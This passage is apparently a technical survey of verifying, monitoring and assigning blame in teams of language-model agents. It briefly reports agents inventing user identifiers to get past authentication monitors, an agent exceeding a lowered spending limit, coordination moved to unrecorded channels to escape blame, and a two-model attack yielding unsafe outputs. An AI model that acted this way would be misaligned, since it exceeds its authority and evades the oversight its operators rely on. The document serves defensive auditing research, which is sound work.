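The omission is at least visible, because the model has no arrow for an input that the algorithm never tested, whereas the payment agent's model may show a refusal that nobody observed. An auditor can also use this analysis to decide what to test. After composing the agent models, the auditor lists, for each of an agent's states, the shared actions that its partners never offer, and tests those directly. For the payment agent, the list contains only "large payment". This takes far fewer tests than learning every agent from scratch, but the list may miss states that the agent reaches only after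 an action its partners never offer.

Direct tests of a language-model agent are harder to interpret. "Large payment" covers every message asking for more than 500 euros, and the agent might refuse a plain request but pay a bill marked urgent. The auditor also has to write the messages that a partner would normally send, and the agent may respond differently to them than to the partner's own messages.

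### When a model survives a change

Replacing an agent's partner doesn't change the agent, so the old model of it remains reliable unless the new partner leads the agent into behaviour that the old partner never brought out. If the agent gets a new prompt or language model, the auditor has to test the old model again, because the agent itself has changed.

The table applies this to the system with only the purchasing and payment agents. It assumes that the models were correct for the original system, that messages have different symbols if an agent responds to them differently, and that each agent behaves the same in direct tests as in the system.

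| Change | Does the payment agent's model from system tests still hold? | Does its model from complete direct tests still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| A new purchasing agent makes only requests that the old one could make, with the same timing | Yes | Yes |
| A new purchasing agent also submits bills over 500 euros | Not for large payments or anything that follows them | Yes |
| A new purchasing agent submits the same bills at shorter intervals | Not for the shorter intervals | Yes, if the tests covered those intervals |
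| The purchasing agent gets a new prompt | Only for requests it could already make | Yes |
| The payment agent gets a new prompt | No guarantee; test it again | No guarantee; test it again |
| A different payment agent takes over | No; learn a new model | No; learn a new model |
| Both agents gain access to a shared folder that the log omits | No guarantee; add the folder to the log and test again | No guarantee; test again with the folder |

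## Testing and verifying a system through its agent models

An auditor with a set of agent models can answer some questions about a system without searching all its joint states. Ten agents with ten states each can have up to 10¹⁰ joint states, but their separate models have only 100 states in total.

Some rules concern a single agent and can be checked using only that agent's model. The drafter's machine has no "draft" arrow from the state "holding a text", so the drafter never writes a second text before sending the first. This holds in every system that contains this drafter, because composing an agent with others can only restrict what it does.

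### Checking a rule that involves two agents

The rule "Nothing is published before a draft exists" concerns both agents. The publisher's model alone is not enough to prove it, because the publisher accepts whatever arrives. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* divides the proof between the agents. Let M₁ and M₂ be two agent models, P the rule, and A an assumption about the surroundings of M₁.

1. M₁ satisfies P in any surroundings that satisfy A.
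2. M₂ satisfies A in any surroundings.

If both statements are true, the composition of M₁ and M₂ satisfies P.

On the news page, M₁ is the publisher and M₂ is the drafter. P requires that no "publish" comes before the first "draft", and A requires that no "send" comes before the first "draft".

Step 1 holds because the publisher starts in the state "free" and can publish only when busy. Only "send" makes it busy, so a "send" must come before the first "publish". By A, a "draft" must come before that "send". Step 2 holds because the drafter starts without a text and can send only when it holds one, which requires a "draft". The system therefore satisfies P.

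A *model checker*, a program that searches every state of a model for violations, can also carry out these steps. For step 1, it composes the publisher with a two-state machine for A and a machine for P that enters an error state if "publish" comes too early. The search finds three reachable combinations of states and no error. Step 2 also requires checking three combinations, while searching the whole system with P requires checking five. The difference is trivial here but can become very large as the number of agents grows.

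If the owner replaces the drafter, the auditor must repeat only step 2, provided that the publisher's model includes behaviour that the old drafter never triggered. Step 2 must hold whatever the publisher does. If the drafter kept to A only while the publisher kept to P, the argument would be circular and would need a different proof rule.

### A second route to the publisher

Suppose the publisher also posts online any file it finds in a shared folder, and neither the log nor the models include this route. If an editor leaves an old press release in the folder before the drafter writes anything, the publisher posts it and the system violates P.

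Both steps of the proof still pass on the models. Step 2 is also true of the real drafter, which never sends anything before drafting. The mistake is in step 1, because the real publisher can become busy without a "send". Testing the whole system would reveal this only if the folder contained a file at the time.

To correct the proof, the auditor adds an action "pick up" to the publisher's alphabet, with an arrow from "free" to "busy". Step 1 then fails on the sequence "pick up, publish". It passes again under the stronger assumption that neither "send" nor "pick up" comes before the first "draft". But the drafter cannot guarantee this because it does not control the folder. Either the auditor must also model everyone who can write to the folder, or the owner must block the folder until a draft exists.

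### Learning the assumption

A suitable assumption is easy to guess for two small machines but hard to find for larger ones. *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) uses L* to find one automatically.

Their learner looks for the *weakest assumption*, which allows every behaviour of the surroundings that cannot lead M₁ to break P. To answer a membership query, the program runs the trace on M₁ and checks whether P can fail. When the learner proposes an assumption, the program tries the two steps in order. If step 1 fails, the assumption allows too much. If step 2 fails, M₂ has a trace that the assumption forbids, and the program replays it on M₁. If P fails, the program has found a real violation. Otherwise the assumption was too strict, and the learner must allow the trace.

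On the news page this takes two rounds.

| Proposed assumption | Step 1 (publisher) | Step 2 (drafter) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "draft" any number of times, but never "send" | passes | fails on "draft, send" | The publisher cannot break P on this trace, so the assumption is too strict |
| "send" only after the first "draft" | passes | passes | The rule holds |

The program has both models, so it can answer every query exactly. Cobleigh and colleagues prove that the search always ends with the correct answer for the models. In the worst case, L* reaches the weakest assumption, which is always enough to settle the question.

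One test of the learning method used control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. The rule being checked concerned a variable shared by two components. Checking it directly meant searching 3,630 states. The learning method took four rounds, never searched more than 464 states at once, and correctly found that the system broke the rule. In this one small case, the method used less memory but took longer, at 8.6 seconds compared with 0.5 seconds for the direct check.

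The learner can also find the weakest assumption without a model of M₂ by using tests in place of step 2. An auditor could give this assumption to a supplier as a specification for any replacement partner. Nam and Alur also automate the division into components in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*.

When nothing is known about the surroundings, an auditor can test an agent's model against every possible input. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) do this in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* for agents with explicit beliefs and goals, such as satellite controllers, then combine the results by logical deduction. This lets them prove that an agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, but not that its belief is correct. Language-model agents have no comparable list of beliefs that a model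 checker could check.

### When shared actions remove the saving

Assume-guarantee reasoning saves work only if the assumption is small. Cobleigh and colleagues expect small assumptions in well-designed systems, whose components have small interfaces. The news page needs only a two-state assumption, even if the drafter's writing process is complicated.

The saving disappears when agents share so many actions that one agent has to keep track of all the others. Suppose nine agents each have one of ten files open and can switch files at any time. A tenth agent may publish only if no two of the nine have the same file open. It has to take part in every switch to track which files are open, so its model needs 10⁹ states, as many as the whole system. The saving is also small when agents strictly take turns, as in the sequential Petri nets of the CoalA experiments.

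No known method avoids these difficulties in every case. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, notes that checking a system described by its separate components is PSPACE-complete. Only two of the studies verified systems of several agents, and both first merged the agents into one machine. The survey lists assume-guarantee contracts between language-model agents as future research.

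### Guarantees from language-model agents

Step 2 requires the drafter to satisfy A on every run, which a prompt cannot ensure. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines 496 places where 40 open-source agent systems call a language model. In 48% of these places, the model's output affects what the program does next or is itself executed. The output is certain to have an intended property only where the surrounding program checks for it.

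The news page's owner could therefore add a check at the handover that blocks "send" until a draft exists. Step 2 would then depend on a few lines of ordinary code instead of the drafter's behaviour. This works for properties that a program can test, such as the draft's existence, but not for its accuracy.

A program can also check assumptions and guarantees during a run. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must keep refunds within an authorised limit, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data. Such an assumption may stop being true partway through a task. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that checks its $20,000 limit once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. The owner then lowers the limit to $10,000, but the agent closes a deal above the new limit.

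Where no program enforces a guarantee, the auditor can at best estimate how often it fails. If the drafter breaks A in at most 1% of runs, and the publisher breaks P while A holds in at most 1% of runs, the system breaks P in at most 2% of runs. For a chain of ten such steps, the bound is 10%.

### Generating tests from a model

A model also gives the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each of its states, including states the system rarely reaches. For example, "draft, send, draft" leads to the state in which the drafter has a text ready and the publisher is still busy. The auditor can then check that the system rejects "send" and allows "publish".

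If an agent behaves randomly, following the route may not be enough. Suppose a drafter rewrites 5% of its texts, independently each time. Three rewrites in a row then occur about once in 8,000 attempts. An auditor who can restore the agent to its state after the second rewrite needs only about 20 attempts on average to see the third.

The *W-method*, which Cobleigh and colleagues suggest for checking learned assumptions, generates a set of tests for a whole model. It visits each state, tries each action there, and adds endings that tell the model's states apart. For the drafter, it produces four traces. "Draft, send" should succeed, while "send", "draft, draft" and "draft, send, send" should fail. Any deterministic agent with at most two states that gives these results behaves exactly like the model.

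The tests are reliable only if the limit on the number of states holds. A drafter that stops permanently after its second text passes all four tests, because it has five states and the tests allow for only two. To allow for three extra states, the auditor has to insert every sequence of three more actions. This makes the test set roughly eight times as large for the drafter's two actions, but about 74,000 times as large for 42 actions.

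### From single agents to teams

Engineers usually test components first, and then test only the interactions between them in the assembled system. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that this approach is unreliable for language-model agents. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices to identify which underlying assumptions such agents weaken.

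Staged testing assumes that a component behaves in the system much as it did alone, and that testers can work out the system's behaviour from its components and their specified interactions. In conventional software, engineers fix the interface between components at design time, but language-model agents interact through text that one agent generates during the run and another interprets. An agent in a team can therefore receive inputs that its testers never tried, so its behaviour alone is a weaker guide to its behaviour in the system. The connections between agents also form as the system runs, so testers have no complete specification of them and are less able to work out the system's behaviour from its components.

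Memory adds to the problem, especially if agents share it, because new information can then change several of them at once.

In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is valid alone, but the three may assume different troop positions and timelines. If the auditor's alphabet has only one symbol for handing over a plan, every agent model can be correct without showing the conflict.

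Richard and colleagues propose four claims that an organisation should support with evidence before it relies on a team of agents.

| Claim to support | Proposed evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the team's behaviour and the single-agent results are measured, limited and traceable to design choices | Repeat scenarios with different team structures; attack the assembled team; review approval when an agent joins | Economical test sets assume that failures involve only a few factors at once, which is unproven for agent teams |
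| Testers can observe and describe the interfaces between agents | Distort messages and measure the effects; record each transfer of authority | The protocols for recording transfers are still new |
| Testers can trace failures to their origin and describe how errors spread | Insert known faults at handovers and follow them | Checks at handovers can miss well-formed messages with wrong content |
| Testers can detect and describe new abilities or goals that emerge in the team | Monitor consistency, tool use and coordination; review approval after large changes | The thresholds for a large change are unvalidated |

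The argument is strongest for agents that exchange free text, because a fixed message format, checked by ordinary code, restores part of the specification that staged testing needs. Richard and colleagues infer the problem from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, not from trials of deployed military systems.

Experiments in other settings support their concern. In work they cite by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time by attacking either model alone. The attacker chose how to combine the models, so the 43% figure does not measure how often a cooperative team would fail.

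*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) compares cooperative teams with single agents built on the same model. Although the agents were individually aligned, the teams behaved differently from the single agents in situations that mattered for safety. Much of the difference came from agents not taking responsibility for the safety of the whole system. Peer review and group chat among the agents did not reliably help. The most reliable solution combined a designated safety lead with a written safety specification for the whole system.

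Team size can also matter. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) studies agents that must agree on a convention, such as a name. Groups could develop a bias that their members did not have individually, and the effect did not change steadily with group size. Testers may therefore learn little about a team of thirty from a test with three agents.

### Comparing an agent with its earlier version

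After an update, an auditor can learn a new model of the agent and search for the shortest trace that only one version allows. The search covers pairs of states, one from each model, so comparing two 100-state models means checking at most 10,000 pairs. The auditor then checks whether the difference affects any rule. For example, if the new drafter can write two texts in a row, the proof about publishing still holds, because the drafter cannot send anything before its first draft.

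Two versions may also allow the same traces but differ in how often they produce them. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the rewriting rate from 5% to 10%, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor needs about 430 independent texts from each version.

Richard and colleagues recommend first measuring how much one version varies between runs with the same configuration, tools and starting memory. Otherwise an auditor may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update. They cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the reported effects of seven designs were smaller than the variation between runs.

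An agent can also change without an update, because its memory grows. Richard and colleagues suggest detecting this by keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent, with its original memory, and regularly giving it a sample of the live agent's inputs. If their outputs differ by more than the normal variation, this suggests that accumulated memory has changed the live agent's behaviour. Varying the memory while keeping everything else fixed can then help identify which memory items are responsible.

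An audit that compares only a team's results can miss changes in how its members behave. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), language-model agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people did, but showed little of the mutual adjustment seen in human pairs. The agents' accounts of who was responsible had little connection to how they had compromised. An auditor should therefore compare what each agent did after each of its partner's moves, and not rely on the agents' explanations.

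### Watching a running system

To monitor a live system, the auditor can follow each agent's projection through that agent's model and raise an alarm when an action has no matching arrow. For deterministic models, the auditor needs to store only one current state per agent, even if the system has billions of joint states. Together, these monitors catch every recorded trace that the composition does not allow.

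An alarm can occur even when no agent has misbehaved, because the model may be incomplete or a new partner may have triggered an ability that the old partner never used. A model with probabilities can warn of a likely violation before it occurs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes the program ProbGuard, which learns a Markov chain from an agent's traces and estimates the risk of a violation. In autonomous-driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. The survey rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in two domains, and nobody has evaluated the program on several agents at once.

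Blocking forbidden actions may not make an agent useful or safe. The same survey describes an experiment with simulated customer-service tasks in which monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they found other unsafe ways to proceed, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. An auditor should therefore also measure how many tasks agents complete both safely and correctly.

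### Agents that belong to different organisations

When an agent's partner belongs to another company, the auditor may have no model of the partner. Assume-guarantee reasoning can still work, because the companies need to share only the assumption A, not their models. The buyer's auditor checks that the purchasing agent follows its rules whenever the seller's agent satisfies A, and the seller's auditor checks that the seller's agent satisfies A.

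The companies must also agree on what the shared actions mean. Reid and colleagues warn that a field such as "deadline" can mean different things to each company, even when they use a common message format. If the seller means the dispatch date and the buyer means the delivery date, both checks can pass and the goods can still arrive late.

The buyer's auditor can monitor A on messages between the companies, but must rely on the seller's records for everything else. Reid and colleagues propose a shared, tamper-evident log in which each company signs the record of its own agents' actions and links every agent to a verified owner. A signature commits the company to its record but does not prove that the record is true.

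Even with full access to one company's agents, an auditor can miss a pattern that involves several companies, such as pricing agents that repeatedly follow one another's increases. Reid and colleagues suggest that the organisations share monitoring data so that, for example, a marketplace operator can look for such patterns across all participants.

They also recommend joint tests in a shared environment. If an organisation does not know its future partners, or no shared environment exists, it can build simulated partners, for instance from copies of its own agent, though Reid and colleagues consider this less realistic. Copies of a purchasing agent would probably also agree about what "deadline" means, so the test would miss the misunderstanding with the seller.

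## Finding which agent caused a failure

When a team of agents fails at a task, its owner wants to know which agent to repair. In *failure attribution*, an auditor uses the trace of the failed run to identify the responsible agent and the *decisive step*, the action that caused the failure. Comparing each agent's actions with its model is not enough, because an agent can cause a failure with an action that its model allows.

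Suppose the news page now has a checker, which reads each text before the publisher receives it. The drafter writes that a tax will rise to 12%, although the correct figure is 10%. The checker approves the text, and the publisher puts it online, as it does with everything it receives.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive step as the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Correcting either the draft or the approval would have prevented the wrong figure from appearing, but the draft came first, so by this definition the drafter is responsible.

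*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every continuation fails. The checker could still have rejected the wrong draft, but nothing could stop publication once the checker approved it, so by this criterion the checker is responsible. An owner needs this answer to find out why the safeguard failed, but needs the previous method's answer to reduce the number of wrong drafts.

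Both definitions have a weak point. Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected one are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this also removes every later mistake, so the first mistake in a run would almost always be decisive, even if it was harmless. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by letting the run continue from the corrected action.

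The second definition is hard to apply to agents that behave randomly. There is nearly always a small chance that some agent will notice a mistake, so failure may become strictly inevitable only at the very end. An auditor could instead treat failure as inevitable once the chance of success falls below a threshold, such as 5%. Chen, Wang and colleagues rely partly on the agents' roles and blame a verifier that misses an error it was supposed to catch.

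### Replacing one agent's action

Both definitions depend on runs that never took place. To judge the checker, the auditor replaces "approve" with "reject", works out how the run would have continued, and compares the outcomes.

An auditor can do this with agent models by putting each one in the state it had reached just before the approval, making the replacement, and following the composition to the end. For the second definition, a model checker can mark every state of the composition that cannot lead to a successful ending. The decisive step is the first one that leads into a marked state.

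An error in the model of the drafter can change which agent is identified as the cause. If the drafter would have corrected the figure after a rejection, the failure was still avoidable when the checker received the text, so the checker caused it under the second definition. If the drafter would have sent the same text again until the deadline passed, the failure was inevitable from the first draft, so the drafter caused it under that definition. A log without rejections doesn't show how the drafter responds to one, and a model learned from such a log may predict that response incorrectly.

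Models can also narrow down which agents may be at fault before the auditor replaces anything. In an earlier formal approach, Farhad Arbab of the Dutch research institute CWI models the components of surveillance drones as state machines whose actions have preferences. A verification tool finds a run that violates a requirement, and the designer looks for the components responsible for the first violating action. For example, a drone may fail to hold its altitude because it flew to the far side of a field, ran out of energy and had to land. The designer can then focus on the component that plans routes and rule out the one that avoids birds of prey. In the news page example, however, the first violating action is "publish", and the publisher had no way to detect that the figure was wrong.

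The other way to find out what would have happened is *replay*. The auditor restores the real system to the moment before the action, replaces the action and lets the real agents continue. This avoids errors in agent models, but the result depends on the choice of replacement. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that draws the replacement from the same agent in the same situation. If the checker approves everything, each draw is another approval, so the outcome never changes and the checker gets no blame.

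In *CausalFlow* (2026), a language model proposes several corrections, and a step counts as responsible if at least one leads to success. With random agents, a corrected run can succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a dataset in which simply rerunning failed tasks repaired 6.9% of them. If every rerun had that chance independently, ten reruns would produce at least one success about 51% of the time.

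Canale and Soulis therefore use the agent's original action as a placebo. They let the agent continue five times after the replacement and five times after the original action, then subtract the second success rate from the first. If four continuations succeed after the replacement and one succeeds after the original action, the replacement scores 60 points instead of 80.

A snapshot of a system can also omit information needed to reproduce a run exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested snapshots in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored snapshots of 24 states and compared each continuation with the original run. The snapshots matched the original states by checksum, but 9 continuations differed when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 when tools failed 20% of the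 time. The snapshots lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once they saved that too, all 24 continuations matched.

This test didn't use a language model, and the final result of a task never changed, so the test doesn't show how often such differences would alter a verdict. If another company hosts the language model, an auditor may be unable to control the randomness at all and may have to compare success rates over many continuations instead.

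### When either of two errors is enough

Suppose the drafter gets the tax rate wrong, and an illustrator independently adds a chart with last year's prices. There is no checker, and either error alone makes the article a failure. Correcting one error doesn't reverse the failure because the other remains, so under the first definition no agent is responsible.

The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a game among its players, gives each agent half the blame. To compute it, the auditor starts from a run in which both agents act correctly and restores their actual behaviour one agent at a time. If the auditor restores the drafter's error first, the run fails, and restoring the illustrator's error then changes nothing. In the opposite order, the illustrator's error causes the failure. Each agent's error causes the failure in one of the two orders, so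 each agent gets ½.

For *n* agents, let v(S) be 1 if the run fails when exactly the agents in the set S behave as they actually did, and 0 if it succeeds. The Shapley value of agent *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of other agents and *s* is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the agents in S come before agent *i*.

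The table compares this with the two definitions for the case where the drafter acts first, the illustrator makes its error regardless, and nobody repairs an error later.

| Which errors cause failure | Earliest correction that reverses it | Earliest step after which all continuations fail | Shapley values (drafter, illustrator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one alone | nobody | drafter | ½, ½ |
| Only both together | drafter | illustrator | ½, ½ |
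| The drafter's alone | drafter | drafter | 1, 0 |

The Shapley values are the same in the first two rows, although the owner has to repair both agents in the first and only one in the second. An auditor should therefore report the outcomes v(S) as well as the Shapley values.

Computing exact values requires finding the outcome for every set of agents. With n agents there are 2ⁿ sets, so each additional agent doubles the work. Ten agents have 1,024 sets, and twenty have more than a million. If the agents behave randomly and each set needs five continuations, ten agents require 5,120 runs. Running agent models takes much less compute than replaying language models, but any error in the agent models then affects many of these outcomes.

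Sampling orders at random helps with larger teams. For twenty agents, 100 orders require at most 1,900 additional runs. If outcomes are fixed and restoring an agent's actual behaviour never turns a failure into a success, the standard error of each value is at most 0.05.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that the Shapley value does not always give agents an incentive to perform better. They also find that the Banzhaf index, which gives every set of other agents equal weight, can assign too much blame. For example, if a run fails when at least two of three agents err, and all three do, each gets blame of ½, for a total of 1½. They extend their methods to cases where the auditor is uncertain about the agents' policies, such as when the auditor uses models learned from logs.

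### Accuracy on recorded failures

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of failed team runs, to test whether language models can attribute failures. Cho and colleagues later used it for learning state machines. It contains 184 logs from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of them, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step. The labelling took about 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

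Zhang and colleagues had a language model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step. Step accuracy fell from about 15% on logs of ten steps to nearly zero on logs approaching 100 steps.

These logs contain the agents' outputs but not their full inputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of the cases. For their benchmark, TraceElephant, they recorded the prompts, messages and tool results that each agent received, as well as the design of each system. The benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems. One of these systems is a single-agent program, whose functional parts they treat as components. They also supply the systems in runnable form, so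 that attribution methods can use replay to test a suspected cause.

| What the method could use | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full traces and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Full inputs helped much more than replay, which raised the number of correctly located steps only from 67 to 73. But the replays were limited and mostly tested single steps. Early errors were the hardest to find. A bad plan, for example, may cause no visible problem until much later. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step was in the first third of the run and 52% when it was in the last third.

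*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace such delayed effects. A language model first lists suspicious steps and draws a graph of which steps depended on which. It adds an arrow only if it judges the earlier step both necessary and sufficient for the later one. A second stage starts from the step most likely to be at fault and searches neighbouring steps in the graph. It estimates how much closer each possible correction would bring the final answer to the right one.

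Wang and colleagues tested DCFA on Who&When with six language models. Average step accuracy was 44.79% on the logs from algorithm-generated systems, compared with 32.28% for the best earlier method. On the longer Magentic-One logs, it was 20.69%, compared with 16.67%. The best results with a single language model were 53.17% and 24.14%, respectively. The second stage raised the approximate overall accuracy from 30.05% to 32.74% and the time per log from 32 to 300 seconds.

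DCFA uses a language model to simulate what would have happened after a correction, without running the corrected system, so the model's mistakes about the other agents affect the verdict just as errors in explicit agent models would. When no single correction is enough, Wang and colleagues define the decisive step as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. But they score each step by what its correction adds once all earlier steps are correct, which is only one of the many orders that the Shapley value averages over. In the case of the wrong text and the wrong chart, correcting the text changes nothing and then correcting the chart leads to success, so the illustrator would get all the blame.

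Liao and colleagues report further gains with a later method that traces how an error spreads and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. It improves on the previous best step accuracy by 4.40 percentage points on the algorithm-generated systems and by 3.45 points on Magentic-One, which is two of the 58 Magentic-One logs. Their counterfactual check also relies on a language model's judgement rather than a replay.

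In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran ten earlier methods, including DCFA, under a common setup. Their own method starts from the final result and works backwards through handovers and repeated content, so that a language model reads only the relevant steps in detail. They tested the methods on Who&When and on LongRCA, a set of 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In the four main comparisons, CoLFA had the highest step accuracy, 1.84 to 3.26 points above the next-best method, and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than that method.

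### What a correct label measures

These accuracy figures depend on where annotators place the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service failures, more often than any trained method in the comparison. In many of these failures, an agent gave up before doing something it should have done, and annotators marked the point where it gave up. Much of a language-model judge's apparent error came from defining the decisive step differently from the annotators. When the researchers explained the annotators' rule to the judge, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

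Allowing only one correct answer also causes problems when several agents err. *ASCon* (2026) therefore uses labels that can list several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps.

Canale and Soulis use their placebo-controlled replay to score each diagnosis without labels. They asked 13 language models to choose and replace one action in each of 62 failed runs of agents working in a simulated online shop. Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most, by 51.3 points, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. There were five runs that no model could repair. Forcing one strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so always choosing the last step is a poor strategy when a diagnosis is scored by whether the repair works. But each run had only one working agent, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can tell which member of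 a team is responsible.

### Audita

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses disputes between companies over who is to blame for an accident, such as one between robots in a warehouse, where the log itself may be forged or incomplete. In the Audita system, each agent signs its messages, cites the messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends. The system then seals the record so that later changes can be detected.

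After an accident, Audita first discards commands whose effects never reached the harmful outcome, then looks for the smallest sets of actions and omissions whose correction would have prevented the harm. In the incidents that Du and Chen test, an agent's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such set that includes something it did or failed to do. In the news page example, the drafter and illustrator would each get ½ if either error alone is enough to cause the harm, and 1 if both are necessary. The degrees therefore distinguish these two cases, which have the same Shapley values, but they are not shares of blame and need not add up to 1.

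Audita reruns the incident to check each cause before reporting it. It also compares each agent's conduct with a list of registered duties, and finds an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and helped to cause the harm. A supervisor can therefore be culpable for failing to send a required stop command.

The guarantees assume that the system can be rerun exactly, that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Du and Chen prove that under these assumptions, an agent that kept to its duties is never found culpable, even if other agents conspire against it. A conspirator can still make an innocent agent a cause of the failure, for example by doing harm only if that agent sends its usual message. In all 600 simulated attacks, the innocent agent became a cause, but Audita never found it culpable.

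Audita cannot also guarantee that it will catch every agent that gives a harmful wrong answer, because an agent may follow all its duties and still make an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that no standard based only on the record can both clear all such agents and catch every harmful error.

In their first test, Du and Chen injected faults into teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, and measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the true ones. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier.

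| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge that names one culprit | 0.589 |
| Replacing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so naming only one culprit would miss the other. The second test, CulpaBench, uses simulated robot incidents based on 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on CulpaBench's five main types of incident. It also named no culprit in 300 accidents that had none, whereas language-model judges always named one.

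Du and Chen calculated the true degrees from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses. Audita's perfect score therefore shows that it applies the definition correctly, but not that the definition is right. The Shapley value scores lower partly because it measures something else. On the weakest of three language models, the Shapley value was closer to the true degrees, with an error of 0.041 compared with Audita's 0.111. Changing only the standard of duty reversed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases, so the results also depend heavily on the list of duties.

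All the evidence comes from simulations. Exact calculation slows as the number of interacting candidate causes grows, from about one second with eight causes to 62 seconds with fourteen. On Who&When, whose logs cannot be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases and the responsible step in 32.1%, no better overall than language-model judges.

Du and Chen also deliberately broke their second assumption by moving 31% of the agents' coordination off the recorded channel. Audita then missed an average of 0.157 of the responsibility. It did not shift this blame to other agents in any of 1,200 trials, but an agent that gave its instructions through an unrecorded folder could escape blame entirely.

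## Separating communication from shared causes and chance

Audita's verdicts depend on the agents influencing one another only through the recorded channel. An auditor can look for other channels by testing whether the agents' actions are correlated, because agents that influence one another tend to act in correlated ways. But shared causes or chance can also produce correlations.

Suppose two agents, A and B, bid for contracts on behalf of competing firms. In each round, each agent simultaneously chooses a high or low bid, and the rules forbid them to share information. Over many rounds, each agent bids high half the time, but both bid high in 41% of rounds. If their bids were independent, both would bid high in 25% of rounds.

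### The product of the policies

The product condition for possible traces has a probabilistic counterpart, which concerns how often they occur. Let hᵢ be agent i's own history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far, and let πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) be the probability that it now chooses action aᵢ. If k agents act at the same moment, the record holds everything that passes between them, and each makes its random choices independently, then

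P(a₁, …, aₖ | h₁, …, hₖ) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₖ(aₖ | hₖ).

If the agents take turns instead, each visible action becomes part of the next agent's history, and the auditor applies the formula one turn at a time.

When the real frequencies differ from this product by more than chance allows, there may be a hidden channel or a common cause, or the record may omit something the agents could legitimately see. In the bidding example, both agents might read a public price list for raw materials. Suppose prices are high in half the rounds, and each agent independently bids high 90% of the time when prices are high and 10% when they are low. Both then bid high in 41% of rounds (½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01). Once the auditor adds the prices to the record and analyzes the high-price and low-price rounds separately, the dependence disappears.

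Two agents can agree often even when their bids are independent. If two copies of one language model each bid high 90% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree in 82% of rounds (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Sharing a model makes their bids dependent only if something about the model varies between rounds and is not recorded, such as a common random seed or an update that changes both copies.

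The auditor's choice of runs can also create dependence. Suppose two agents, A and B, each make an error in 10% of runs, independently, and either error makes the run fail. Among the failed runs, A made an error in 10% of those where B did and in all of those where B did not. An auditor who studied only failed runs would see a strong negative association between the two agents' errors, even though they are independent across all runs.

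### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how far two agents' choices depart from independence. In bits, it is

I(A; B) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

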